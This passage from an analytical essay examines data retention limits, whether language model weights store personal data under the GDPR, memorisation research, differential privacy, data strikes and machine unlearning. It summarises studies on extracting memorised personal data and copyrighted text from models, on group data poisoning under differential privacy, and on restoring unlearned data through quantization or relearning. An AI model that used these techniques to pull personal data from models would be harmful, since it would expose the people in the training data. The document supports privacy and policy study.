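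Operators need new data because models go out of date. Of the six models in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), the one with the earliest training cutoff, September 2022, gave the most stale answers, as expected, since more had changed after its cutoff. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on legal questions, reviews earlier work in which newer models, though more capable, often declined faster on tasks about events after their release. It also describes a study of medical questions in which models tended to repeat superseded findings because their training data contained so much old literature.

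The measured size of this decline depends on the test. When a language model wrote the questions, leading models in *Test of Time* (2025) did no worse on scientific papers published after their training ended. They did do worse when asked to fill in words blanked out of the same papers. Operators can make up for an ageing model by letting it search the web, though it then depends on people continuing to publish there.

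### When search engines shortened their retention periods

Search engines provided the nearest thing to a real-world trial of retention limits. In April 2008, an advisory group of European privacy regulators urged them to keep logs for less time. Yahoo cut its retention period from 13 months to 3 that December, and Microsoft's Bing cut its own from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. Google made no change during this time. In *Search Engines and Data Retention*, Chiou and Tucker (2017) used these differences to test whether the search results got worse.

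The researchers could not observe the quality of the results directly, so they looked at where British users went next. Someone who leaves a search engine for another search page has probably not found what they wanted. If the shorter retention period had harmed Bing's results, more of its users should have searched again after January 2010, compared with users of Yahoo and Google in the same weeks.

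Chiou and Tucker found no sign of this. Over a two-month window, the share of Bing's outgoing visits that went to a typical search site fell by 0.0516 percentage points relative to the other engines, with a standard error of 0.0405. A fall means fewer repeated searches, but this one is too small to distinguish from chance. An average search site received 0.85% of outgoing clicks, so repeated searches are unlikely to have risen by more than about 3%.

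The other estimates are much weaker evidence. Yahoo's was −0.0148, but its standard error of 0.122 means the estimate is also consistent with a rise of about a quarter. Bing's standard error grows to 0.140 over a six-month window. The study is therefore fairly convincing evidence that Bing's results did not get worse in the first couple of months, but it provides much less evidence about what happened later or at Yahoo.

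After six months, Bing removed the internet address attached to each search but kept the text, so it could still learn which results people wanted when they typed a given phrase. It mostly lost the ability to connect one person's searches over time. Removing the addresses might not count as anonymising the log under the GDPR, and a rule that forced search engines to delete the queries themselves could do more damage. The technology has also changed, since this happened more than a decade before search engines began to write answers with language models.

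In April 2011 Yahoo went back to keeping logs for 18 months, saying that it had to keep up with its competitors. Its chief trust officer explained that personalised services required more data on how users behaved. Chiou and Tucker detected no change in repeated searches after this either. Yahoo may have overestimated the value of its old logs, or it may have wanted them for things that repeated searches do not measure, such as shopping recommendations and customised news. Chiou and Tucker also mention fraud prevention and the testing of new algorithms as possible benefits. In bargaining, the company's belief may matter more than the truth, because an operator that thinks it needs old data will make concessions to keep it.

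### Film recommendations from shorter histories

In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) tested how much of a person's history recommender systems need. These systems might seem to depend more on long histories, because they try to learn each person's taste. The study was about the GDPR's data minimisation rule, but the experiment also bears on storage limitation.

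In one study, researchers took film ratings from about 2,500 people, each of whom had rated at least 45 films. They kept the full data of 70% of these people and hid most of the ratings of the other 30%. One algorithm summarised each person's taste in 30 numbers. When it had only 15 randomly chosen ratings for each person in the second group, its average error on a five-star scale rose from 0.818 to 0.828, even though 79% of that group's data was withheld. The error of another algorithm, which looks for people with similar ratings, rose more, from 0.915 to 0.963.

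A retention limit would leave the newest ratings rather than a random selection. With only the 15 most recent ratings, the errors were 0.837 and 0.974, slightly worse than with random ones. Biega and colleagues think this is because they tested the systems on ratings from any point in a person's history. Recent ratings might be more useful in a real service, which has to predict what someone will watch tonight.

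Some individuals had large losses that don't show up in the averages, so withholding data can hurt the person who does it. The service as a whole was barely affected, because the algorithms still had everyone else's complete histories. The experiment did not test the effect of a retention limit, which would shorten all the histories at once.

### Whether the GDPR reduced storage

Companies in the EU seem to hold less data because of the GDPR. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, compared European and American customers of a large cloud-computing provider. They estimated that the GDPR led European firms to store 26% less data than comparable American firms and to process 15% less. The firms behaved as if data had become 20% more expensive on average.

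These figures reflect the whole regulation, including its rules on consent and the threat of fines, so nobody can say how much of the drop is due to storage limitation. They also do not distinguish between old records that firms deleted and new ones they never collected. A firm that cuts back when data becomes more expensive will presumably start with the records it values least, so a quarter less data could mean only a small loss of value.

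### A worked example

Suppose an operator collects the same amount of data each year, worth 100 units when new, and the data loses half its value every seven years, roughly as Reddit text did. After ten years, the newest year's data is worth 100 units, the previous year's about 91, and the year before that about 82. The whole stock is worth about 667 units. A three-year retention limit would leave the operator with only the newest three years of data, worth about 273 units. It would lose 70% of its records but 59% of the stock's value.

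Now suppose that a fifth of the operator's users withhold their data for three years. By the end, all the data the operator may lawfully hold dates from the strike, so its stock is 20% smaller than it would otherwise have been. An operator with no limit would by then have thirteen years of data, which would have been worth about 768 units without the strike. The strike reduces that by 55 units, or about 7%.

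| Length of the strike | Loss of stock with a three-year limit | Loss of stock with no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7% | 3% |
| 2 years | 14% | 5% |
| 3 years | 20% | 7% |
| 10 years | 20% | 15% |

A retention limit therefore makes withholding data take effect sooner. If the operator could keep old data indefinitely, the strikers would need far longer than ten years to come close to causing the same loss.

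Diminishing returns make the effect on the product much smaller. If the model's error is proportional to the stock raised to the power −0.1, then after three years the strike raises the error by about 2.3% for the operator with a limit and about 0.7% for the operator without one. The limit roughly triples the strike's effect, but customers may still not notice it.

On the same assumptions, the retention limit itself raises the operator's error by about 9%, as its stock of data falls from 667 units to 273. That is about four times the 2.3% increase caused by the strike. An operator in this position has good reason to lobby against the limit but little reason to offer its users anything, because they can bargain only over the strike and can't lift the limit.

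A limit also strengthens a strike more when the data loses value slowly. If the data lost half its value in three years, like text about world news, an operator without a limit would lose about 11% of its stock in the strike. If the data aged as slowly as text about history, it would lose only about 5%. With a three-year limit, the operator would lose 20% in both cases.

The example discounts each year's data at a fixed rate, however much of it there is. Valavi and colleagues show in theory that no such rate can be right. An infinite amount of seven-year-old data has a finite equivalent size, but discounting it by half would leave it infinite. The discount therefore has to grow with the size of the dataset. The half-lives in their second paper do come from a fixed rate, but they apply to samples of 100 megabytes. Old data is probably worth less to a large operator than the example assumes.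 The operator without a limit would then depend more on recent data and would lose more than 7% in the strike. The strikers would have more leverage than the example suggests, but less of it would come from the retention limit.

### Whether limits favour large companies

Retention limits could help the biggest operators. A company with a billion users can replace its expired data in weeks, whereas a small one may need years to collect enough data for a decent product and might have to delete what it has before then.

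The two papers by Valavi and colleagues identify opposing effects of ageing data on competition. *Time and the Value of Data* finds that a large archive is less of a barrier to newcomers when data ages, because a rival can match it with a modest amount of recent data. According to *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, when data ages quickly the advantage passes to whoever has the largest flow of new data, which usually means the most users, and regulators should watch for concentration in such markets. A retention limit resembles very fast ageing because the data becomes worthless to the operator on a fixed date, so both effects should apply.

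The effect of a limit on competition depends on the rival. The operator in the worked example has ten years of data worth 667 units. A newcomer that has collected 50 units a year for three years has a stock worth about 136 units, so the operator has nearly five times as much. A three-year limit cuts that lead to two to one. But a small rival that has collected 20 units a year for the same ten years gains nothing. It has a fifth as much data as the operator both before and after the limit, and its stock falls from 133 units to 55. That may be too little to build anything useful, because models hardly improve until they have a certain minimum of data. The small rival also loses stored data that Valavi and colleagues advise small companies to build up.

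Chiou and Tucker conclude that old search data gives a company less of an advantage in market share than people sometimes suppose. If so, retention limits would do little to help or harm competition. But their evidence comes from the two smaller search engines, and they say that a change of policy at Google would be worth studying.

The GDPR partly avoids the problem because it does not set the same retention period for everyone. A small company that needs three years to gather the data a large one collects in a week can argue that keeping data for three years is necessary for its purpose, while the large company would struggle to make that argument. The rule would therefore favour smaller companies if supervisory authorities applied it this way.

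If they did not, and limits drove small rivals out of the market, people would lose some of the leverage that the limits were supposed to give them. The remaining companies would depend heavily on fresh data, but each would have so many users that a strike would need an enormous number of people to matter. People would also have fewer competitors to take their data to.

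## Whether a trained model stores personal data

The storage limitation rule extends from the training data to the trained model only if the model's weights contain personal data. European regulators have disagreed since 2024 about whether they do. The answer depends partly on how much of its training data a model memorises, which researchers have measured in some detail.

### The argument that weights are not personal data

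The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, one of Germany's regional supervisory authorities, has made the fullest case for the operators' position that a trained model stores no personal data. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) explains that software first cuts text into tokens, so that the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". During training, the weights come to reflect how likely "ller" is to follow "Mü" in a given context. The commissioner regards this as a pattern in the German language rather than information about Ms Müller. The CJEU has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. The paper argues that fragments such as "ller", and the numbers that relate them to other fragments, do not point to anyone in this way.

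Researchers have got models to reproduce personal data from their training text, but the commissioner doubts that this changes the legal position. Under CJEU case law, data is personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate time, cost or labour. Most people lack the skills to extract training data, and bypassing an operator's safeguards might be a crime in Germany. People would also need the training data, which operators rarely publish, to tell whether a model had reproduced a real record or made one up.

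On this view, an operator can store its weights indefinitely. According to a footnote in the paper, the principles in Article 5, including storage limitation, do not apply to the model itself. People would still have rights over what users type into a chatbot and what it produces, and operators would still have to follow the GDPR during training.

The point about tokens is not very convincing, because an ordinary text file is also a series of numbers, each standing for a letter that relates to nobody. Both the file and the model contain someone's address if there is a practical way to recover it. One person's address is enough for the GDPR to apply, even though, as the commissioner points out, a model has no key that would restore all of its training text, unlike an encrypted file. The argument about disproportionate effort is better, because it could well be right about some models, but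 it is a factual claim whose strength depends on the model and on the progress of research on extraction. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), has since stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

### The EDPB's test and the CNIL's method

Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a supervisory authority has to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model qualifies only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training data is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, "intentionally or not". The authority must consider all the means that the operator or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have access, is reasonably likely to use.

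The likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model must be insignificant "for any data subject". Read literally, this means that a model trained on text about hundreds of millions of people would fail if it readily gave out one person's phone number. The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant", so it is unclear how high a likelihood it would accept. It does allow for context, so a model that only a company's own staff can use may need less resistance to attack than one that anybody can download. A few kinds of model can never pass, such as one tuned on recordings of somebody's voice to imitate it.

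An operator that claims its model is anonymous has to prove it. If an authority cannot confirm the claim from the operator's documents, it may conclude that the operator has breached its duty of accountability under Article 5(2). The authority does not have to extract anyone's data from the model first. This helps data producers, who cannot inspect the weights themselves.

The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) turns this test into roughly the following procedure for developers.

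1. A developer that trained its model on personal data must analyse the model's status and document the result.
2. It looks for signs of memorisation. These include names or exact birth dates in the training data, people with unusual characteristics, duplicated records, a large number of weights relative to the amount of data, and fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) on personal data. One sign can be enough to show a high risk, and the absence of all of them proves nothing.
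3. In most cases it then has to attack its own model, starting with the easiest methods.
4. If personal data comes out by means that someone is reasonably likely to use, the GDPR applies to the model. The developer can stop there and treat every type of data in the training set as equally exposed, or run harder tests to find out which types really are.
5. It repeats the analysis regularly, because methods of extraction improve.

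In one of the CNIL's examples, an organisation trains a large language model on unaltered web datasets. The CNIL concludes that the organisation must run the attacks. Most general-purpose chatbots probably started from a similar model.

A developer whose model fails can instead place it inside a system that filters the outputs, restricts access and prevents anyone from copying the weights. If tests show that people are very unlikely to get personal data out of the system, using the system may fall outside the GDPR even though the model does not. This mostly helps the developer's customers, since the developer still holds weights that contain personal data. If somebody later finds a way to extract that data, the CNIL may require the developer to retrain the model or withdraw it, depending on how serious the incident is.

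### The same weights in different hands

Whether data is personal can also depend on who holds it. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the consultancy Deloitte, and several people complained that nobody had told them. In the resulting decision, *EDPS v SRB*, summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the court held that pseudonymised data is not personal data for every holder in every case. The comments could be personal data for the SRB, which was able to trace them to the people who wrote them, but not for a recipient that was unable to do so. The SRB still had to tell people about the transfer, because that duty depends on whether the SRB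 could identify them when it collected the comments.

The court was applying the data protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does, and the case did not involve AI. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) nevertheless welcomed the ruling as helpful for training AI models. The member states' proposed Article 25a would write a similar idea into the GDPR. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) had already applied this reasoning to the models themselves, suggesting that the few personal details a language model has memorised are held in pseudonymised form, with the prompt as the key. On this view, the details are personal data only where someone is reasonably likely to use that prompt.

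A developer that has both the weights and the training files is much better placed to recognise a real person in an output than a company that rents the model. The same weights might therefore be personal data for the developer but not for its customers. That would help the leverage argument, because it is the developer that data producers want to bargain with.

It could also help a developer that complies with a retention limit on its training files argue that the weights are anonymous, because once the files are deleted, the developer can no longer check whether an output matches a real record. The argument would be weak for data such as email addresses, which often identify their owners without any file. It is also hard to reconcile with the EDPB's opinion, which predates the ruling by almost nine months and takes into account the means of identification available to other people as well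 as to the operator.

### How much models memorise

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much small language models can memorise in total by training them on random sequences of tokens. These sequences contain no patterns to learn, so a model that predicts one better than chance must have memorised part of it. The amount memorised rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) arrived at about 0.8 bits with a similar method, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work.

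If the figure of 3.6 bits per weight also holds for larger models, a model with 8 billion weights can memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens. Spread evenly over those tokens, its capacity is about 0.002 bits per token. A conversation of a thousand tokens would get about 2 bits, enough to record the answers to two yes-or-no questions.

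Their experiments on web text support this. After they carefully removed duplicates and made the dataset large enough, their models reproduced training text no more often than text they had not been trained on. They predict that for most current language models, a standard statistical test could not detect whether an average record was in the training data. The Hamburg commissioner's conclusion therefore seems about right for a typical record.

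But models do not spread their capacity evenly, and 3.6 gigabytes is enough for the plain text of several thousand novels. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some completely, including the first Harry Potter novel, which it could output in full, almost word for word.

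Repetition explains much of the difference. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted made-up biographies in the training text of models with up to 8 billion weights. They chose at random how many copies of each to plant, which let them separate the effect of repetition from other factors. They then tested whether someone could tell the planted biographies from similar ones left out of the training text. The results below come from their largest model, trained on 500 billion tokens, and guessing would score 50%.

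| Copies in the training text | How often the best test ranked a planted biography above one left out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 4 | 69% |
| 16 | 90% |
| 64 | 100% |

When a smaller training set contained 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who already had most of the biography could infer the missing details nearly every time. An attacker who had only the name did much worse. Larger models needed fewer copies to memorise the same text. Earlier results reviewed in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) suggest that memorisation grows with the logarithm of both model size and the number of copies, so each doubling adds about the same amount.

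Real personal data shows a similar pattern. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile, a public training dataset. They gave each model the text that came before each item and checked whether the model then reproduced the item exactly. Pythia-6.9B, the largest model they tested, reproduced 13.6% of the items, and the smallest reproduced 2.7%. Pythia-6.9B's rate was about 20% for email addresses, 14% for IP addresses and 3% for most phone numbers.

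A rate of 13.6% does not look insignificant. But anyone who has the text preceding an email address has probably seen the address too, so an operator could argue that the model discloses nothing new. The Pythia models also date from 2023, and some developers have since started filtering personal data out of their training text.

The EDPB's words "intentionally or not" also cover people who come across personal data by accident. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared the outputs of three open models with their complete training text. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, at most 3 outputs in 10,000 were exact copies of at least 50 tokens from that text. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, between 14 and 52 in 10,000 were. With no prompt, or just one common word, the models usually reproduced about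 as much as they did from openings, though most of it was software licences, code and templates. These models therefore seem to disclose personal data by accident only rarely, but a popular chatbot produces so many answers that it could still happen often.

### Whose data is most at risk

On this evidence, a large language model with no filtering or special training would probably fail the EDPB's test if a regulator took "any data subject" literally. It would fail because of a minority of people, and those most at risk are the ones whose details appear many times, such as public figures or someone whose email address is at the bottom of every message on a mailing list. A person whose comments each appear once in a huge dataset is at much less risk and has much less basis for claiming that the model stores their data.

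Whether a model memorises a text also depends on when the text appears in training. When Wei and colleagues planted text only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised it. The model retained text from the last quarter better than text spread evenly across training. An operator that fine-tunes a finished model on its users' chats is using them when the risk of memorisation is highest, and the CNIL lists fine-tuning on personal data as a warning sign. Users of such a service may have a stronger legal claim over the model than people who wrote old web pages.

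Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive data by training on more text, because their models memorised the same biographies less well when the dataset was five times as large. A retention limit that shrinks the training set would conflict with this advice and could make the next model memorise the remaining records better. An operator could cite that as a reason to keep everything. A regulator might reply that the operator should instead remove duplicates and filter out personal details, which would reduce memorisation without more data.

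### California and the copyright cases

A California statute has settled part of what European regulators are still debating. Assembly Bill 1008, which took effect in January 2025, amended the state's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, to say that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as AI systems that can output it. While the bill was before the legislature, the Hamburg paper dismayed its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*.

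The California law also forbids companies from keeping personal information longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed. On a plain reading, this limit now covers a model that can output the information. But the law exempts most publicly available information, so it gives little protection to people whose data an operator scraped from the open web. It should give more protection to private chats and account data.

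Courts have faced a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, which licenses music for songwriters and publishers, in its case against OpenAI over song lyrics. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* that the court held that memorising the lyrics in a model counts as reproducing them. German law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining. The court accepted that this permission covers assembling a training dataset, but not that it covers memorisation in the model.

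The ruling undercuts the Hamburg argument about tokens because the court looked at whole sequences rather than at what a single token means. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court found the tokens making up the lyrics often had probabilities close to 100%. The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

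A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite result about a different model. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a photo agency sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. The court later gave Getty permission to appeal.

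The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, and both are compatible with the EDPB's approach of looking at each model separately. In Munich, simple prompts produced recognisable lyrics, which many websites had presumably published. In London, the judge found that the weights did not contain the photographs. Neither court ruled on personal data, and the copyright question is whether a model contains a particular work, not whether it contains information about an identifiable person. Still, a regulator who wanted to show that weights can store text would find the Munich judgment useful.

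### How long an operator could keep a model that contains personal data

If a regulator decides that a model contains personal data, storage limitation would apply to the model's weights. But by the logic of *Digi*, the weights would have their own retention period, separate from that of the training files. The weights' purpose is to run a service, so the operator could argue that it needs them for as long as it offers that service.

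Operators often replace their models within a year or two and then have less use for the old weights. A retention limit would therefore mainly affect models that an operator has withdrawn but archived, and the operator would lose relatively little by deleting them. In the earlier example of the conversation from January 2026, the operator would not have to retire the model in January 2027 just because the weights were found to be personal data.

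Such a finding would matter more for other reasons. People could object to the operator's use of their data in the model or ask for its erasure, although removing it from the weights is technically difficult. A court could also weigh their interests against the operator's, as the CJEU did in *SCHUFA*, and conclude that the operator must stop using the model while it is still valuable. Only people whose data the model contains have these rights, so someone whose comments left no trace in the weights could not rely on them.

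### Differential privacy

An operator that wants its model to count as anonymous has a reason to make sure that no single person's data affects it much. Differential privacy is a way of training that guarantees this mathematically, and both the EDPB and the CNIL treat it as evidence in an operator's favour. Let *d* and *d′* be two datasets that differ in one record, and let *M* be a training method that involves some randomness. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, give the standard definition. The method is differentially private if, for every set *S* of models that it might produce,

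Pr[*M*(*d*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*d′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

The number *ε* limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome, so a smaller *ε* means stronger privacy. The number *δ* is a small allowance for exceeding that limit, such as one in 100,000.

The definition of differential privacy also limits what a person can gain by threatening to withdraw her record. Let *S* be all the models bad enough to lose the operator customers, and suppose the operator has a 1% chance of getting one if she takes part. With an *ε* of 0.1, its chance if she leaves is at most about 1.1%, plus *δ*. This guarantee protects her privacy, but it also makes her threat to leave almost worthless. She probably has little leverage even without differential privacy, since one record in billions hardly affects a large model, but differential privacy lets the operator be certain of this.

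The guarantee weakens for groups because it covers only one record at a time. If ten people leave, the limit applies ten times over, so the factor e^*ε* becomes e^(10*ε*), and the *δ* terms also add up. In the example, the operator's chance of a bad model could rise from 1% to about 2.7%. For a group of 47 or more, the formula's upper bound exceeds 100%, so it sets no limit. Differential privacy then no longer rules out that the group could ruin the model, but what its members can do depends on how much the operator needs their data.

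If the guarantee applies to single records, someone who has written a thousand forum posts gets far less protection than someone who has written one. The EDPB's test is about people, not records, so an operator that wanted to satisfy it would have to treat all of a person's posts as a single record.

Many real systems use a much larger *ε* than 0.1. Solanki and colleagues tested values from 1 to 15, and at 15 the formula allows one record to change a probability by a factor of more than three million. An operator could therefore advertise differential privacy while promising almost no protection. The CNIL asks for "acceptable levels" of differential privacy, but which levels are acceptable is open to dispute.

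Solanki and colleagues also studied how differential privacy affects people who act together. The usual method limits how much each record can change the weights at each training step, then adds random noise. The noise masks one person's influence. But when a group's records all change the weights in the same direction, their combined influence grows with the size of the group, while the noise stays the same.

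In experiments by Solanki and colleagues, a group altered its own data to teach a model a false association. For example, job applicants inserted an unusual character throughout their CVs so that the model would link it to a particular skill. The researchers looked for the smallest group that could succeed almost every time, using CVs, handwritten digits, photographs and bank marketing records. In all four cases, stricter privacy meant the group had to be larger. But an operator could not stop such groups completely without making its model much less accurate. The researchers warn that companies might use privacy as a pretext for resisting collective action, though they found no specific evidence that any company has done so.

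These were small classifiers, not chatbots, and the groups supplied misleading data instead of withholding it. A data strike might work better, because an operator using differential privacy needs more data to reach the same accuracy. Suppose an operator averages a number across its users and adds enough noise to protect each of them. The noise it needs is inversely proportional to the number of users, so if a fifth of them leave, the error from the noise rises by 25%, while the ordinary sampling error rises by only about 12%. With a billion users both errors are tiny, so this would help strikers mainly against smaller operators or those with very strict privacy settings.

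## Removing a person's data from a trained model

Even if the law treats a model's weights as personal data, a retention limit can work on them in practice only if the operator can remove the data. The only sure way to do this is to retrain the model without it. Other methods need less computation, but most stop the model from repeating the data while leaving much of what it learned in place. That may be enough to protect privacy, but it gives little leverage over the operator, who still benefits from data it was supposed to delete.

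### The standard of success

Machine unlearning methods are meant to remove the influence of chosen training data without retraining the model from scratch. A method usually counts as successful if nobody could tell the resulting model from one trained without the data.

Comparing the two models weight by weight would not work, because training involves chance. The computer takes the examples in a random order, for instance, so two training runs on identical data give different weights. The standard therefore compares how likely each possible model is. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define it roughly as follows. Let *D* be the training data, *F* the part to remove, and *D*∖*F* everything else. Let *U* be the model that comes out of training on *D* and then unlearning *F*, and let *R* be a model trained only on *D*∖*F*. Unlearning is exact if, for every set *S* of possible models,

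Pr[*U* ∈ *S*] = Pr[*R* ∈ *S*]

Unlearning is approximate if the two distributions are merely close, by some measure and up to some tolerance that the operator has to state. A common version borrows its measure from differential privacy:

Pr[*U* ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*R* ∈ *S*] + *δ*, and the same with *U* and *R* exchanged.

A loose tolerance makes the approximate standard almost meaningless. An operator that trained with differential privacy already meets it for any single record, at the same *ε* and *δ*, without doing anything when a person asks for deletion. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, reject this as a form of deletion because the record still has some influence. To rule out any influence, *ε* and *δ* would both have to be zero, and a model trained that way could learn nothing.

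A person asking for deletion might not expect that a correctly unlearned model may still state facts about her. The standard permits this when other documents in the training data give the same facts, because the retrained model may state them too.

Unlearning also requires removing the abilities a model gained from the data. Yoon and colleagues describe a company that trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by another company's model, and its model gets better at mathematics in general. If a model trained without those solutions would be worse at mathematics, the unlearned model has to be worse too, and refusing to repeat the solutions is not enough. Data producers who want leverage need this kind of deletion because it takes away what the operator gained.

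### Full retraining and sharded training

An operator retrains a model in full by deleting the records from its training files, starting again with random weights and repeating the whole of training. This guarantees that the deleted records have no influence on the new model. It takes as much computation as training a new model, whether the operator removes one record or a million, and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls full retraining computationally prohibitive for modern language models.

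Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method with the same guarantee. They call it SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated", and it has to be in place before training begins:

1. The operator divides its data at random into, say, 20 shards, with each record in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. It adds the shard's data in 50 slices and saves the weights before each new slice.
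3. To use the system, it gives the same input to all 20 models and takes a majority vote.
4. To delete a record, it goes back to the weights saved just before that record's slice, removes the record, and trains that one model again from there.

Suppose the operator splits a million records into 20 shards of 50,000 and trains one model on each. Deleting one record affects only one model, so retraining takes at most 5% of the computation of full retraining. Because each shard is divided into slices, the operator repeats on average only about two-thirds of that model's training, which reduces the computation to about 3.4%. If the record is in the last slice, the deletion takes about 1/510 of the computation of full retraining.

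The savings disappear quickly when many people ask at once, because their records are in different shards. With 20 shards, and ignoring the slices, the formula in Bourtoule and colleagues' paper gives these costs:

| Requests handled together | Share of all data to retrain on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |

Sixty people out of a million are therefore enough to make the operator retrain nearly everything. This could help a data strike, but further requests made at the same time add almost no work for the operator. If 100,000 people ask for deletion together, the operator still retrains only once, and on slightly less data than before.

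SISA also makes models less accurate, because each one learns from a fraction of the data. In tests by Bourtoule and colleagues, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on simple tasks, such as recognising house numbers. On ImageNet, which has a thousand kinds of object, it fell by about 19 points, and retraining was only 1.36 times faster. The loss was much smaller when they first trained a model on public images and sharded only the later training for a particular task. An operator that used its users' chats only for fine-tuning could do the same, though this would not help the people whose web pages went into the original model.

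SISA is so far impractical for large language models. An operator would have to train 20 of them and run all 20 to answer each question. Using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each deletion but leaves more models to maintain. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, still treats this trade-off as unsolved. An operator also cannot apply SISA to a model that it has already trained in the ordinary way. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that even partial retraining takes too much computation for models with billions of weights.

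### Approximate unlearning by further training

Most research on language models therefore starts from the finished model and trains it a little more. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. The operator shows the model the text it wants to remove and adjusts the weights to make that text less likely. Done alone, this tends to ruin the model, so the operator trains it at the same time on text it wants to keep. The two aims make up one quantity to minimise:

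*L*(forget) + *α* × *L*(retain)

The first term is high when the model still predicts the unwanted text well, and the second is high when it predicts the other text badly. The number *α* balances the two terms. A popular variant, negative preference optimisation, treats the unwanted text as an answer that users disliked.

Approximate methods are faster than retraining. In *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), which used small image classifiers, retraining took up to 12 minutes, while the approximate methods took between a few seconds and about a minute. However, they usually come with no guarantee that the result is close to what retraining would produce. Some do have a mathematical proof of this, but nearly all of those are for simpler systems such as classifiers, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*.

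How hard it is to remove a person's data depends partly on when the model learned it. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) formalizes this difference in a proof. If the model learned the data only in fine-tuning, the operator can return to the earlier weights, which never contained it. If the model learned it in its original training, the operator has no earlier trained version without it and has to find new weights. Under the proof's assumptions, this always damages the model's other abilities to some extent.

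Chat users are again better placed than people who wrote old web pages, provided that the operator kept the weights from before fine-tuning. However, going back to those weights would also remove everything useful that the model learned from the rest of the fine-tuning data. The proof leaves out this loss because it measures the damage against the model before fine-tuning.

### Whether the removed data comes back

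By 2024, researchers had found that data removed in this way often returned. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had models unlearn news articles and the Harry Potter books, then compressed the models by quantization, a routine step that stores each weight less precisely to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the models' other abilities, the models retained on average 21% of the unwanted knowledge before compression and 83% after compression to four bits, which allows 16 possible values for each weight.

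Compression can undo unlearning because it rounds the model's weights. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.43 and compression then rounds to the nearest tenth. Both numbers become 0.4, so the change is lost. Unlearning methods make small changes to avoid harming the model. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that a change of less than half a rounding step will often disappear, and that if this happens to enough weights, the compressed model is practically the same as the model before unlearning.

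Further training can also bring the data back. In one kind of test, researchers remove a set of facts, retrain the model on some of them and check whether it recovers the others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which more than 88% of the knowledge returned after state-of-the-art methods were used to remove it. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes how fine-tuning on unrelated data can reverse unlearning, so operators, who routinely fine-tune their models, could restore the data unintentionally. According to work reviewed in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a user can sometimes recover the data just by rephrasing the question or asking it in another language.

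An experiment by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, suggests why. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical. When they gave both models Korean text again, the bilingual model learned it much faster, so its weights still held something useful for Korean even though its outputs had changed.

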